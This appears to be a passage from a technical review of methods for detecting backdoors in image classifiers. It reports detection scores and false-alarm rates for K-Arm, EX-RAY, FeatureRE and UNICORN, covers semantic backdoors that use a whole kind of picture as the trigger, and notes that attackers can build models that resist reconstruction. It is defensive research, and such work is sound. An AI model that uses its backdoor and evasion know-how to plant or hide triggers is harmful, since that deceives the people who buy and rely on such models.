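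The false-alarm rate is less certain, because only ten of the models were clean. The detector standardises its scores within each model and flags the model if the highest is at least 2. If 50 class scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would reach that threshold about two times in three. Only one clean model reached it, so the real scores evidently don't fit those assumptions, but a defender should check the threshold on other clean models before relying on it. All three errors occurred on datasets whose classes the models already had difficulty distinguishing.

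### When the trigger is a kind of picture

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a whole kind of picture, with no added pattern. The attacker picks a kind of picture that does not belong to the classifier's task and trains the model to assign it to one of the existing classes. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 model that classifies pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. The usual search, by contrast, is for a change that turns a clean image into a triggered one.

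Each test of K-Arm used 14 clean and 14 backdoored models. The score was the share of backdoored models detected plus the share of clean models labeled clean, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect detector scores 1. K-Arm scored 0.36 on normally trained CIFAR-10 models and between −0.07 and 0 in the other five tests. EX-RAY scored at most 0.21 on models trained on ten ImageNet classes.

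The paper's own method compares the suspect model with reference models that the defender trains, some clean and some with other semantic backdoors. It runs the same images through all of them and measures how much the suspect's logits differ from those of the clean models. With ordinary test images, the method separated clean from backdoored models perfectly on both datasets when the models had moderate adversarial training.

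The comparison requires the original training data and the full training procedure, which a buyer of a finished model rarely has. It also takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. Because the test measures any departure from the agreed procedure, a provider who merely trained for too few rounds could cause a false alarm.

Berta and colleagues can also generate pictures that suggest what the backdoor responds to. They take the features $r$ of a real picture of class $t$, then look for features $u$ that the model assigns to the same class but that point in a different direction:

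$$\min_u\;0.1\,\cos(r,u)-p_t(u)$$

A second search produces a picture with roughly those features. For the backdoored horse class, the pictures looked like fruit. This comes closest to reconstructing a semantic trigger, but it recovers a theme rather than a pattern the defender can stamp on other images.

Clean models also assign unfamiliar pictures to some class, often one of the same few. Berta and colleagues call such cases unintended semantic backdoors. So if a model classifies an unfamiliar picture as a horse with high confidence, that is not enough to show that anyone planted a backdoor.

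### The cost of a wider search

Attackers who know about gradient-based reconstruction can make models that resist it, so even a search covering many kinds of trigger cannot guarantee that a model is clean. Widening the search also makes false alarms more likely, because it allows more image changes that cause misclassification even though nobody planted them as triggers.

Wang, Mei and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying how far FeatureRE could alter an image, using 20 clean models and 20 with an input-aware trigger. With the tightest limit, FeatureRE detected 18 of the backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. The default limit gave 19 detections and one false alarm, and the loosest gave 20 detections and three false alarms. These rates are rough because there were so few models, but where backdoors are rare, moving from the default to the loosest limit would add many more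 false alarms than detections.

Running several narrow searches has a similar drawback, because each adds its own false alarms. The threshold for each search also has to account for how well natural triggers of that kind work. UNICORN flags a model if a recovered trigger works on more than 90% of images, but in the survey of natural triggers, a photo filter that nobody had planted reached 94% on one CIFAR-10 model.
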